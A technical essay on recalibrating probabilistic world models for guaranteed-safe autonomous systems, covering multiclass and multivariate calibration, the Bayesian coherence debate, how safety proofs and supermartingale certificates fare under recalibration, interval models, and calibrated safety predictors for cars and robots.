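The list of classes usually reflects how someone labelled the training data, and the safety specification may group them differently. If the specification treats cyclists and pedestrians alike, one option is to recalibrate the merged class and then split its corrected probability between the two in their original proportions. The resulting probabilities are coherent, and the correction applies directly to the event used in the specification.

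In isotonic regression with two classes, the separate maps are mirror images, so their outputs sum to 1. With three or more classes they usually don't, so engineers divide each output by the total. Suppose the maps give 0.6 for vehicle, 0.3 for cyclist and 0.3 for pedestrian. The sum is 1.2, so the final probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. In another image with the same pedestrian score, the maps might give 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and the pedestrian's final probability would be 0.33. The final probabilities sum to 1 in both images, but if 30% was the right figure for pedestrians in both, the division has made both forecasts wrong. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, warns that correcting each class independently may distort the relative probabilities. With many classes, isotonic regression could also return zero for every class, which makes the division impossible.

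One way to improve on this is to account for the division while fitting the maps. Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, present one method that does this and another that fits cumulative probabilities instead. They developed both because class-by-class isotonic regression had done worse than parametric methods on problems with many classes. The new methods consistently improved log loss and expected calibration error on a range of text and image datasets.

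### Several variables at once

Many dangers arise only when two things happen together. A road ices over when it is both wet and cold, so a forecast of ice depends on the joint distribution of rain and temperature. Suppose a recalibrated model correctly gives rain a probability of 0.1 and frost a probability of 0.1. The chance of both could still be anything from 0, if they never coincide, to 0.1, if they always do. If they are independent, it is 0.01. If each occurs when a normal variable crosses a threshold, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.03.

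A verifier that has only the two separate probabilities must allow for the worst case of 0.1, which is ten times the figure for independent events. Assuming independence gives the lower figure, which may be badly wrong. Checking that figure against the laws of probability would not reveal the mistake, because it is consistent with them.

The standard way to describe the missing information is a copula, which is a joint distribution of variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, states that any joint distribution F of variables with separate distributions F₁ to F_L can be written as

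F(y₁, …, y_L) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_L(y_L))

for some copula C. Correcting F₁ to F_L one at a time leaves C undetermined. This is good news in one respect, because an engineer can correct the separate distributions with any of the usual methods and choose the copula afterwards.

The choice is hard when there are many variables. Schefzik and colleagues give the example of five weather quantities on a grid of 500 by 500 points, at ten heights and 72 forecast times, which makes 900 million variables. Ensemble copula coupling avoids fitting a copula to all of these by borrowing one from the original forecasts. It works as follows:

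1. Correct the distribution of each variable separately, for instance with ensemble model output statistics (EMOS).
2. If the ensemble has M members, take M values from each corrected distribution. Evenly spaced quantiles worked best in Schefzik and colleagues' tests.
3. Put these values in the same order as the original ones. The member that had the highest temperature gets the highest corrected temperature, and so on for every variable.

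In an example with three members, the corrected values are −2, 0 and 2 °C for temperature and 1, 3 and 6 mm for rain.

| Member | Original temperature | Original rain | Corrected temperature | Corrected rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 °C | 0 mm | 2 °C | 1 mm |
| B | 1 °C | 4 mm | −2 °C | 6 mm |
| C | 2 °C | 2 mm | 0 °C | 3 mm |

Member B was both the coldest and the wettest member of the original ensemble, and it still is after the correction. It now has frost and heavy precipitation together, a combination that could not be seen in the original ensemble or in either corrected distribution alone. If the engineer had matched the corrected values at random, the coldest value would have had only a one-in-three chance of being paired with the wettest.

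Schefzik and colleagues tested the method on a year of forecasts from the 50-member European ensemble for Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg. The table gives the energy score of the two-day-ahead forecasts for the three cities together. This score extends the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to several variables, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Original ensemble | 2.342 | 1.478 |
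| Each city corrected separately | 1.929 | 1.473 |
| Ensemble copula coupling | 1.927 | 1.428 |

For temperature, correcting each city separately gave almost all of the improvement, because the cities are 250 to 400 kilometres apart and temperature errors at that distance are nearly unrelated. Pressure errors extend over much larger areas, so separate correction barely improved the joint pressure forecast, and most of the gain came from restoring the order. Temperature forecasts also need reordering at shorter distances. On a map of 1,221 grid boxes, independent draws from the corrected distributions produced a noisy pattern unlike real weather, and reordering them removed the noise.

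The method has two limits that matter for a safety guarantee. First, it assumes the original model gets the dependence between variables right, at least in terms of ranks. Schefzik and colleagues consider this defensible for weather models, which solve the equations of atmospheric physics, but recommend checking it. The assumption may be less defensible for a model learned from data. Second, the corrected ensemble has only as many members as the original. With 50 members, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, so a combination with a true probability of one in a thousand will usually get a probability of zero.

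The Schaake shuffle, which Martyn Clark and colleagues introduced in 2004, takes the order from past observations instead. The engineer picks as many historical days as there are ensemble members and arranges the corrected values in the same order as the weather on those days. The dependence then comes from real weather, which helps if the model gets the dependence wrong. The standard version doesn't take today's conditions into account when selecting days, so Clark and colleagues suggested choosing days that resemble the current forecast. A car would need something similar, because the link between hard braking and skidding on an average day is a poor guide to the link on ice.

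It is also hard to check whether a joint correction has worked. Schefzik and colleagues applied their joint tests to at most three variables at a time, because such tests lose power as the number of variables grows.

### Quantile mapping in climate models

Climate scientists often correct simulations with quantile mapping, which replaces each simulated value by the observed value at the same quantile:

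corrected x = F_obs⁻¹(F_model(x))

If 10% of a model's simulated days are colder than 2 °C and 10% of real days are colder than −1 °C, recalibration changes a simulated 2 °C to −1 °C. Recalibrating each variable separately in this way gives it the right distribution over the reference period, but can distort the relationships between variables.

Correcting a day's maximum and minimum temperatures separately can produce an impossible result, with the minimum above the maximum. Suppose that in some range of temperatures the map for the maximum subtracts 3 °C and the map for the minimum adds 2 °C. A simulated day with a maximum of 10 °C and a minimum of 7 °C then gets a maximum of 7 °C and a minimum of 9 °C, even though each correction may be right on average for its own variable. The engineer can prevent this by correcting the maximum and the daily range instead, keeping the range above zero,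 and subtracting the range from the maximum to get the minimum.

Quantile mapping with strictly increasing maps preserves the order of each variable's values, so it also preserves the model's copula, including any errors in it. If the model produces too few days that are both hot and dry, mapping temperature and rainfall separately won't add the missing ones. Ordinary correlations can still change, because they depend on the values as well as their order. Schefzik and colleagues show that correlations stay the same when each map only shifts and stretches its variable.

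### The Bayesian dispute

An older objection to recalibration concerns forecasters who learn as they go. In Bayesian statistics, probabilities express degrees of belief, and a coherent forecaster updates them by conditioning on new evidence. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that such a forecaster must expect to be well calibrated.

A forecaster starts with one joint distribution over everything that might be observed. Each day they use it to calculate the probability of rain tomorrow, given everything observed so far. Someone then selects days for a test, using any rule that depends only on what was known before the outcome, such as picking every day with a forecast near 30% or every day that follows a rainy one. Dawid proved that, with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own distribution, the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of rain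 on the selected days approaches zero as the number of selected days grows without limit.

For the proof, let eᵢ be the forecast error on the i-th selected day, meaning the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Given the past, the forecaster expects this error to be zero, and its variance is at most ¼. The weighted sum

e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + …

therefore has a variance of at most ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A sum of this kind (a martingale with bounded variance) settles down to a finite value with probability 1. By a standard result called Kronecker's lemma, the plain average (e₁ + … + e_k)/k must then shrink to zero, which is what the theorem claims.

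Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the many days when a forecaster said 30%. Recalibrating would mean changing the next 30% forecast to 20%. But if the forecaster is coherent, that 30% already takes the whole record into account, so the change would give one event two probabilities on the same evidence. Dawid concluded that recalibrating sequential forecasts is incoherent. Someone who wrote down all the forecasts in advance doesn't have this problem, because they can treat the record as new evidence and update in the ordinary way.

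Dawid took this as a reason to doubt the theory of coherence, since no sensible forecaster is certain of being well calibrated. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent, but will soon be proved wrong. He also pointed out that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a theorem about infinite sequences.

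Seidenfeld argued that long-run calibration doesn't help choose between coherent opinions, because every coherent forecaster is almost sure of achieving it. He also argued that judging forecasters by their short-run calibration encourages them to hide what they know. Suppose it has rained on four of the ten days when a forecaster said 30%, and the forecaster is now certain that tomorrow will be dry. Saying 30% again would improve the forecaster's calibration by lowering the frequency of rain on those days from 40% to 36%. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no incentive to report a probability they don't believe.

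Dawid had wondered whether some coherent distribution could correct itself well enough to be calibrated whatever happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none can. Whatever the forecaster's method, the chance of rain could depend on the forecast p. If p is at most one half, it rains with probability p + ½, and otherwise with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 20% then brings rain 70% of the time, and a forecast of 80% brings it 20% of the time. The forecast never equals the probability of rain. Real weather doesn't react to forecasts, but other drivers may react to a car that acts on its own forecasts.

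Most of this dispute is less serious for a recalibrated model. Dawid himself thought the dilemma harmless for a constructed statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because people use it only tentatively and change it when its predictions fail. An engineer who recalibrates a car's world model doesn't have to assume that the model's original probabilities are right. The original and corrected models can each be coherent, even though recalibration isn't a Bayesian update. Their coherence doesn't establish that the corrected model stays consistent from one time step to the next.

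By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster expects to pass every calibration test the theorem permits, whereas recalibration may only ensure that the forecasts pass the test used to fit the recalibration map. For example, a forecaster's 30% forecasts may be correct on average after recalibration but still be too high or too low on days that follow a rainy day.

Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, show how the choice of test cases can turn a correct Bayesian answer into a wrong one. The posterior distribution, which describes what to believe about an unknown quantity after seeing the data, often takes too much computation to calculate exactly, and fast approximations tend to be too narrow. They correct this by drawing many values of the unknown quantity from the prior distribution (the beliefs held before seeing the data), simulating data from each,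 running the approximation, and checking how often its intervals contain the true value. They then widen the intervals by whatever factor gives the right coverage. In a test where they had deliberately made the posterior three times too narrow, the method found factors between 2.98 and 3.17, depending on the interval.

Many of the simulated values may be far from any value that fits the real data, which is a reason to draw them from the posterior instead. Cai and colleagues worked out the effect of doing this in a case where the exact answer is known. The unknown quantity θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation y equals θ plus noise with variance 1.

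| | Mean of θ | Standard deviation | Chance that θ is negative, if y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | y/2 | 0.71 | 24% |
| After recalibration on draws from the posterior | 3y/4 | 0.61 | 11% |

The original posterior was already exact, yet recalibration shifted it and made it overconfident. The simulated values of θ centre on y/2, and so do the data simulated from them. Bayesian inference pulls each estimate halfway towards the prior mean of zero, so the new estimates centre on y/4. They look too low compared with the simulated values, so the procedure raises them. But an exact posterior is calibrated on average over the prior, and it need not be calibrated on average over cases chosen because they resemble the data.

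Cai and colleagues think drawing from the posterior could still work in hierarchical models, where many similar groups, such as schools, provide repeated cases within one dataset. They also note that their methods correct one quantity at a time, and that even a perfect correction of this kind would not calibrate the joint distribution.

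## Does a safety proof survive recalibration of the model it was made for?

Recalibrating a transition model gives another valid transition model, but a safety proof made for the original model does not apply to it. If the correction is very small, a simple bound limits how much the probability of harm can have changed. In most cases, though, the engineer has to run the verifier again. Even a new proof can be badly wrong about harms that take several steps to develop, because forecasts that are calibrated one step ahead can still give sequences the wrong probabilities.

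### A valid model, but a new one

A transition model is coherent over time if it gives a proper probability distribution over next states for each state and action. Multiplying the one-step probabilities along a sequence then gives the probability of that sequence. So if an engineer recalibrates each next-state distribution in a way that keeps it proper, such as temperature scaling over a fixed list of states, a verifier can still use the resulting transition model.

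A safety proof may not carry over if the engineer corrects each forecast range separately, as weather forecasters often do, because the corrected probabilities can contradict each other. Suppose a recalibrated model of two states gives an 80% chance of staying in the same state at each step. The chance of being in the starting state two steps later must then be 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If a separate correction for two-step forecasts gives 60%, the verifier has two different probabilities for the same event. If the correction keeps adapting during use, the next-state probabilities depend on the history as well as the current state, so the verifier would have to include the correction's current settings in the state.

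The original safety proof is still correct, but only for the original model. If that model assigns a collision probability of 0.00001 to each step, a verifier can prove that the risk over 100 steps is at most 0.001. If recalibration triples the probability at each step, the risk over 100 steps becomes about 0.003, so the proven bound does not hold for the recalibrated model.

### How far the probability of harm can move

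One measure of a correction's size is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose recalibration changes every next-state distribution by at most δ by this measure, and the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) stays the same.

Imagine running the original and recalibrated models side by side from the same state. Their next-state distributions overlap in at least 1 − δ of their probability, so one can draw the two next states together in a way that makes them equal with probability at least 1 − δ. The two runs are then identical for n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. Harm can occur in one run and not the other only if they separate, so

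|new probability of harm − old probability of harm| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ nδ

If the verifier proved a risk of at most 0.001 over n = 100 steps, and δ = 0.0001, the guarantee for the recalibrated model is a risk of at most 0.001 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.011, which is eleven times the original bound.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the bound 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ in a more general form that covers any specification about the first n steps. They also showed that the bound is tight. For example, if harm is impossible in the old model and has probability δ at each step in the new one, the probabilities of harm within n steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. The bound also gives a precise meaning to the ε that Dalrymple and colleagues use for the chance that a world model is wrong at each step, since ε can be the total variation distance between the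 model and reality.

Useful corrections are usually much larger than 0.0001. Widening a normal forecast by 1% moves it by about 0.0048, which would add 0.48 to the risk bound over 100 steps. Doubling the standard deviation moves the forecast by 0.32, and nδ passes 1 at the fourth step. To keep δ at 0.0001, the engineer could widen the forecasts by only about 0.02%.

The bound is this loose because it treats any shift in probability as a shift from safety to certain harm. When a distribution moves by δ, the average of any function changes by at most δ times the function's range, an inequality that appears in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Applying it to the old model's probability of harm from each next state gives a finer bound. If the correction only moves probability among states where this risk is between 0 and 0.001, and δ is 0.0001 per step, the total change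 over 100 steps is at most 100 × 0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.00001. But a correction for overconfidence typically moves probability into the tails, where the dangerous states are, so the finer bound may not help in the cases that matter most.

### Rechecking a supermartingale certificate

Some proofs, such as those that use a supermartingale certificate, are easier to reuse. The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state and whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next. To bound the risk of a collision, the verifier looks for a V that is never negative, is at least 1 at every collision, and is 0.001 at the starting state. By a standard inequality, the probability that V ever reaches 1, and therefore the probability of a collision, is at most 0.001 over any number of steps.

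The values of V at the start and at a collision do not depend on the transition probabilities, so recalibration leaves those conditions intact. What the engineer must recheck is the condition on expected values, for every state s and the action the policy takes there:

Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′) ≤ V(s)

where P now stands for the recalibrated probabilities. If recalibration has made new states reachable, the conditions must hold there too.

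For example, a car may be in a state where V = 0.010. With probability 0.9 the gap ahead widens and V falls to 0.004, and with probability 0.1 it narrows and V rises to 0.050. The expected value is 0.0086, which is below 0.010, so the condition holds. It still holds if recalibration raises the chance of a narrower gap to 0.13, but at 0.15 the expected value is 0.0109 and the condition fails. Rechecking the condition is much easier than finding a new V.

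If the check fails, the system may still be safe, but V no longer proves it. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves 0.01 towards its target at each step or slips back by the same distance. With a 25% chance of slipping, its distance from the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, so using that distance as V proves that the robot will arrive. If recalibration raises the chance of slipping to 60% on a short steep section, the expected distance increases there and the proof fails. The robot would still reach the target with probability 1, because it can retry the steep section as often as it needs to, but proving this requires a different function.

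Certificates of this second kind, which prove that a system will eventually reach a target, are known as ranking supermartingales. They require V to fall by at least some amount on average at every state outside the target. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, worked out when such a certificate carries over from one model to another. If V falls by at least ε′ in the first model and its largest value is B, it remains valid in the second whenever

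η < ε′/B

where η is the sum of all the absolute differences between the two models' transition probabilities. They tested the condition on seven small models, using the expected number of steps to the target as V, which makes ε′ equal to 1. Four of the results:

| Test model | η | B | Guaranteed decrease (1 − Bη) | Smallest actual decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.010 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
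| Cycle, 10% chance of progress | 0.020 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Cycle, 1% chance of progress | 0.017 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.7 | 0.96 |

The certificate stayed valid in all seven, although the condition failed in three. The formula multiplies the total error by the largest value of V, even if the error and that value occur in quite different states. Their proof only uses the error at one state at a time, so the largest such error could replace η. An engineer who recalibrates a model knows both sets of probabilities and can calculate the actual decrease, so they don't need the formula at that stage. It is useful for the remaining gap between the recalibrated model and reality, where the true probabilities are unknown.

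A monitor can also test the certificate while the system runs. Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step that V will change by more than the certificate allows. It raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. While the certificate holds, no betting strategy can increase this wealth on average, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

One version of the monitor gave more weight to observations from similar states, and another weighted all past observations equally. In a simulated building that lost 8% more heat than the design assumed, the first version detected the problem in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, while the second never detected it. In another system, weakening the controller by 5% broke the certificate throughout every run, but each version detected this in fewer than half of the runs. The absence of an alarm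 is therefore only weak evidence that a certificate still holds.

### Deleted transitions

If isotonic regression assigns a transition a probability of exactly zero, that transition disappears from the model, which can change which states are reachable.

If the deleted transition is the only route to harm, the verifier will correctly report that harm has probability zero in the recalibrated model, however long the system runs. But if the real system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making that transition at each step, the chance of harm over 1,000 steps is 63%.

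Deleting a transition that leads towards a target has the opposite effect. If that transition was the only way out of a state, the system is stuck there forever in the recalibrated model, and no ranking supermartingale exists. Removing an exit with probability 0.0001 changes that state's transition distribution by only 0.0001 in total variation distance, but it lowers the probability of eventually leaving from 1 to 0. The nδ bound doesn't rule this out, because it only covers a fixed number of steps.

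Akshay and colleagues show that a learner must see any transition needed to reach the target before it can certify that the target is reachable. It takes about 3,000 tries from the state where a transition starts to have a 95% chance of seeing it if its probability is 0.001, and more if it is rarer. So no fixed number of samples is enough unless the nonzero transition probabilities have a known lower limit.

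They prove that a certificate can be learned with such a limit, p, but their theorem assumes extreme accuracy. If the farthest state is D steps from the target, a total error below (p/2)ᴰ/D is sufficient. For p = 0.01 and D = 5, that is less than one part in a trillion. They leave open whether this much accuracy is necessary, and their experiments suggest that it often isn't.

Temperature scaling avoids the problem because it keeps positive probabilities positive and zeros at zero. An engineer who prefers isotonic regression could replace each zero it produces with a small positive number, ideally an upper confidence limit.

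### What calibrated dynamics guarantee

Recalibrating a transition model can certainly make a system perform better. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed adding one step to the usual training loop for systems that plan with a learned model:

1. Run the system and record its transitions.
2. Split all the recorded transitions into a training set and a calibration set.
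3. Train the transition model on the first set.
4. Fit a recalibration map on the second.
5. Plan with the recalibrated model, and start again.

One experiment was about ordering perishable groceries for a supermarket chain. Unlike Kuleshov's earlier grocery experiment, it included the same network without recalibration for comparison. The table gives the losses in units of stock.

| Ordering method | Wasted | Demand not met | Total loss |
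|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated model | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 |
| Same model, not recalibrated | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 |
| Always stock 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 |

Recalibration reduced the total loss by 18% based on these figures, though the paper's text gives 14%. Orders based on the original model were too small, so there was less waste but stock often ran out.

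In another experiment, a simulated running robot came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. Malik and colleagues also tested an algorithm that estimates a confidence interval for each option's reward and picks the option with the highest upper limit. On census data, recalibration raised the algorithm's reward from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. Recalibration made no real difference on two artificial datasets that fitted the algorithm's assumptions.

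They support the method with a theorem that the value of a policy under the true dynamics equals its value under any calibrated dynamics. Value is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If the theorem held as stated, it would settle most of the problem, because a safety proof could treat harm as a negative reward and a calibrated model would give the right answer.

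The proof in the appendix shows that the theorem's guarantee holds only on average across states. It draws the current state from the policy's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state under the true dynamics. A calibrated model's predicted probability of each next state, averaged over this distribution, matches how often that state occurs, so the model gives the correct average for any function of the next state.

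The appendix applies this to a single step and uses the true values for everything afterwards, but the argument extends to later steps. The model predicts the correct overall frequency of each next state, so a run that starts from the stationary distribution stays in it under the model too. The expected reward per step is then the same in the model and the real system, and if the reward depends only on the state, both values equal that expected reward divided by 1 − γ.

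The theorem averages over states, weighted by how often this policy actually visits them. It does not guarantee that the value is right from any particular starting state, or for another policy that visits different states. It also does not cover harms that depend on several steps together.

### A calibrated model that gets sequences wrong

For example, a system might have a good and a bad state and stay in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. In the long run, it spends half its time in each. Suppose a model ignores the current state and always gives each next state a probability of 0.5. This model is calibrated, and even auto-calibrated, because it always makes the same forecast and each state does occur half the time. As the theorem requires, it also gives the correct average reward.

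| Starting from the long-run distribution | Truth | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad at a given step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad for three consecutive steps | 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 | 0.5³ = 0.125 |
| Bad for ten consecutive steps | 0.194 | 0.001 |

If the bad state is fog, the car might cope with two steps of it but not three. A verifier would then put the risk for three given steps at 12.5%, when it is 40.5%. The verifier's estimate is too low by a factor of about three over three steps and nearly 200 over ten. Real hazards often persist in this way. A wet road is usually still wet a second later, and a faulty sensor usually stays faulty.

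No recalibration map that depends only on the forecast can fix this, because the map has to leave 0.5 unchanged. The engineer could instead fit separate corrections for the good and bad states, which would recover the true probabilities. With thousands of states, this takes far more data, and the engineer would have to group similar states. For a specification about sequences, it would make sense to group the states where trouble tends to continue separately from the others. The engineer could then compare the predicted and observed frequencies of whole sequences on held-out runs.

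### Temperature by step and by sequence

An engineer can apply a temperature to each step of a forecast or to whole sequences, and the two methods give different results. Suppose a vehicle ahead will brake with probability 0.6 or swerve with probability 0.4. If it brakes, it is equally likely to stop or drive on, and if it swerves, only one continuation is possible. A temperature of 2 makes the corrected probabilities proportional to the square roots of the original ones.

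| Sequence | Original | T = 2 at each step | T = 2 on whole sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes, then stops | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.317 |
| Brakes, then drives on | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.317 |
| Swerves | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Applying the temperature at each step raises the chance of a swerve from 0.4 to √0.4/(√0.6 + √0.4) = 0.45. Applying the same temperature to whole sequences lowers it to √0.4/(√0.3 + √0.3 + √0.4) = 0.37, because the braking branch divides into two sequences. A finer list of classes changed the result of temperature scaling for a single forecast in the same way.

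*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls step-by-step temperature scaling a "myopic" approximation to scaling whole sequences. Language models use the step-by-step version because scaling whole texts exactly would require a sum over every possible text. The paper instead fine-tunes the model to approximate the sequence version, which in its experiments gave a better trade-off between likely and varied outputs.

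With the myopic version, raising the temperature can also make outcomes less uncertain. Mattei and Loureiro give an example with two yes/no steps. One outcome of the first step has probability 0.51 and leads to a nearly even second step, while the other leads to a nearly certain one. Raising the temperature from a low value makes the outcome that leads to the nearly certain step more common, and for a while this reduces the uncertainty about the second step faster than it increases the uncertainty about the first. Going from T = 0.1 to T = 0.33 lowers the entropy of the pair from 1.08 to 1.06. The effect is small, but it means that a higher temperature is not always the cautious choice.

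Scaling by step still seems better for a transition model. Scaling whole sequences makes the next-state probabilities depend on the length of the forecast. In the table, the chance of a swerve would be 0.45 if the forecast ended after the first step. The engineer should avoid fitting a temperature on whole sequences and then applying it at each step.

### Proofs over intervals of probabilities

A verifier can prove a result for many models at once, so that the proof doesn't depend on one exact set of probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows this, since the world model may be a set of models. An interval Markov decision process is a common way to describe such a set. It gives each transition's probability a lower and an upper limit, such as 0.001 and 0.02, and the verifier calculates the highest probability of harm that any choice within the limits could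 produce. If the proof succeeds, it covers the original model and any recalibrated version that stays within the limits.

When computing the probability of reaching a harmful state, the verifier can easily find the worst choice at each step. Suppose the probability limits are 0.90 to 0.98 for a safe gap, 0.01 to 0.09 for a short gap and 0.001 to 0.02 for a collision. The verifier starts from the three lower limits, which add up to 0.911, and assigns the remaining 0.089 to the most dangerous outcomes first. The collision gets its maximum of 0.02, the short gap gets 0.08, and the safe gap stays at 0.90.

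The limits can come from data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes the usual approach, which divides the permitted error evenly among all the uncertain transitions and calculates a confidence interval for each. With 100 such transitions and 95% confidence overall, each interval needs 99.95% confidence.

This can make the result very loose. If the system visited a state 10,000 times and never moved from it to a harmful state, the upper limit on the probability of that transition is 0.00083 by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution. At that rate, the upper limit on the probability of harm over 100 steps is 8%. Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but cruder, gives 0.020 per step and 87% over 100 steps. Lowering the 100-step limit to 0.1% with the Clopper–Pearson method would take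 about 830,000 visits to each state without harm. The calculation also applies the worst case in every state and at every step, which is very unlikely to be true of the real system.

Verification is also harder when a transition's probability interval includes zero. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call a model stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower limit above zero. In a stable model, the same states are reachable whatever the exact probabilities are, so questions about what happens with probability 1 have the same answers as in an ordinary model. If a transition's interval runs from 0 to 0.02, the transition may be impossible in the worst case, and verification becomes a game against an opponent who chooses the probabilities. This game can be very large, since a single action with 21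 possible next states can have 3.9 million extreme distributions to consider. For stable models, Bahmani and colleagues avoid listing these distributions by solving a series of small linear programs.

They also derive guarantees for intervals learned from samples, and *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses interval models to design controllers from data. Both need intervals that contain the true transition probabilities. A Venn-Abers interval does not meet this requirement because it isn't a confidence interval for the true risk.

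Conformal prediction doesn't provide such limits either, since its error rate is an average over all cases and may be much higher in the most dangerous states. If the verifier uses a new 95% set of next states at each step, the 5% error allowed at each step can add up to 100% after 20 steps. An engineer can avoid this by calibrating whole runs. The score for each held-out run is its largest forecast error at any step, and the conformal threshold on that score gives a band around the forecast. If a new run is exchangeable with the held-out ones, the band contains its entire path with probability at least 95%. If the verifier also proves that every path within the band is safe, the probability of harm is at most 5%.

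## Can one recalibrate the predicted safety probability instead of the model?

An engineer can leave the world model unchanged and correct its predicted probability that a run will be safe, using runs that turned out safe or unsafe. The corrected probability can be right on average even if the model is poor. But it applies to only one specification and one population of runs, and it provides no guarantee about the model.

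One example is the model that left out how long fog lasts, and so gave three foggy steps in a row a probability of 12.5% instead of 40.5%. Recalibrating its one-step forecasts could not fix this error, but an engineer can correct the probability by counting how often three foggy steps in a row occur in recorded runs, without knowing what the model got wrong.

### One number for a whole population

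The simplest version corrects a robot's overall success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in many simulated environments and test the real robot in a few of the same ones. Their estimate is

(average simulated result) + (average of real minus simulated result in the paired environments)

Suppose the policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated environments. In 50 of those environments, the real robot succeeds 39 times and the simulated one 44 times. The real success rate is 10 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate is 80%.

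Their confidence interval is valid for any number of trials and any simulator, as long as the environments are independent draws from the population of interest and the engineers choose at random which ones to test on hardware. A better simulator only makes the interval narrower. In their experiments, simulation reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20% to 25%, but they give an example where the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

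If the simulator matches the real robot's overall success rate p but disagrees with the robot in a share d of environments, the paired differences have variance d. Real results alone have variance p(1 − p), so even unlimited simulation helps this estimate only if d is below p(1 − p). For a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time, that limit is about one environment in 1,000. The simulator must therefore predict more than half of the individual failures, in addition to matching the overall failure rate.

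### A probability for each moment

A car that has to decide whether to hand control to a backup needs a probability for its current situation. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict from a robot's recent camera images whether it will be safe a given number of steps later. Their main design works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses each image into a short code.
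2. A forecaster predicts the codes of later images. Together with the encoder, it forms the world model.
3. An evaluator estimates the probability that the forecast situation is safe.
4. A recalibration map corrects this probability. Mao and colleagues try seven kinds, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression, and keep the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

They tested it on a simulated racing car that must stay on the track, a simulated cart that must keep a pole within six degrees of upright, and the Donkey Car, a small camera-driven car that must stay in the right-hand lane. The table shows one of their best predictors, whose forecaster is a transformer. The last column is the share of unsafe outcomes that the predictor labelled safe.

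| Testbed | Steps ahead | ECE before → after | Unsafe outcomes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 1.4% → 0.1% | 18% |
| Racing car | 180 | 5.2% → 0.02% | 36% |
| Cart pole | 10 | 1.0% → 0.3% | 4% |
| Cart pole | 30 | 25.9% → 1.1% | 28% |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 6.6% → 0.4% | 32% |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 22.1% → 14.6% | 42% |

At 180 steps, the racing car's probabilities are almost perfectly calibrated, yet the predictor misses more than a third of unsafe outcomes.

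Across all eight predictors, three testbeds and three horizons, recalibration lowered the ECE in 71 of 72 cases. The exact figures need some caution, because the square of the ECE can never exceed the Brier score on the same predictions, yet it does in eight of the 144 reported pairs of ECE and Brier score. For example, one cart pole network has an ECE of 0.74, which implies a Brier score of at least 0.55, but its reported Brier score is 0.19. None of the pairs behind the table above has this problem.

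Mao and colleagues also tried networks that predict safety directly from images, without a separate forecaster. These networks missed 43% to 54% of unsafe outcomes on the racing car at 180 steps, compared with 34% to 36% for the designs with a forecaster. Neither design had a clear advantage at the longest horizons on the other two testbeds.

### Adapting to distorted forecasts

Forecast images are often blurred or discoloured, so an evaluator trained on real images can misjudge them. Labelling enough forecasts by hand would be slow, so Mao and colleagues adapt the evaluator without safety labels. They make several altered copies of each forecast image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and average the evaluator's predictions over the copies. They then adjust the evaluator with one small training step that makes this average more decisive.

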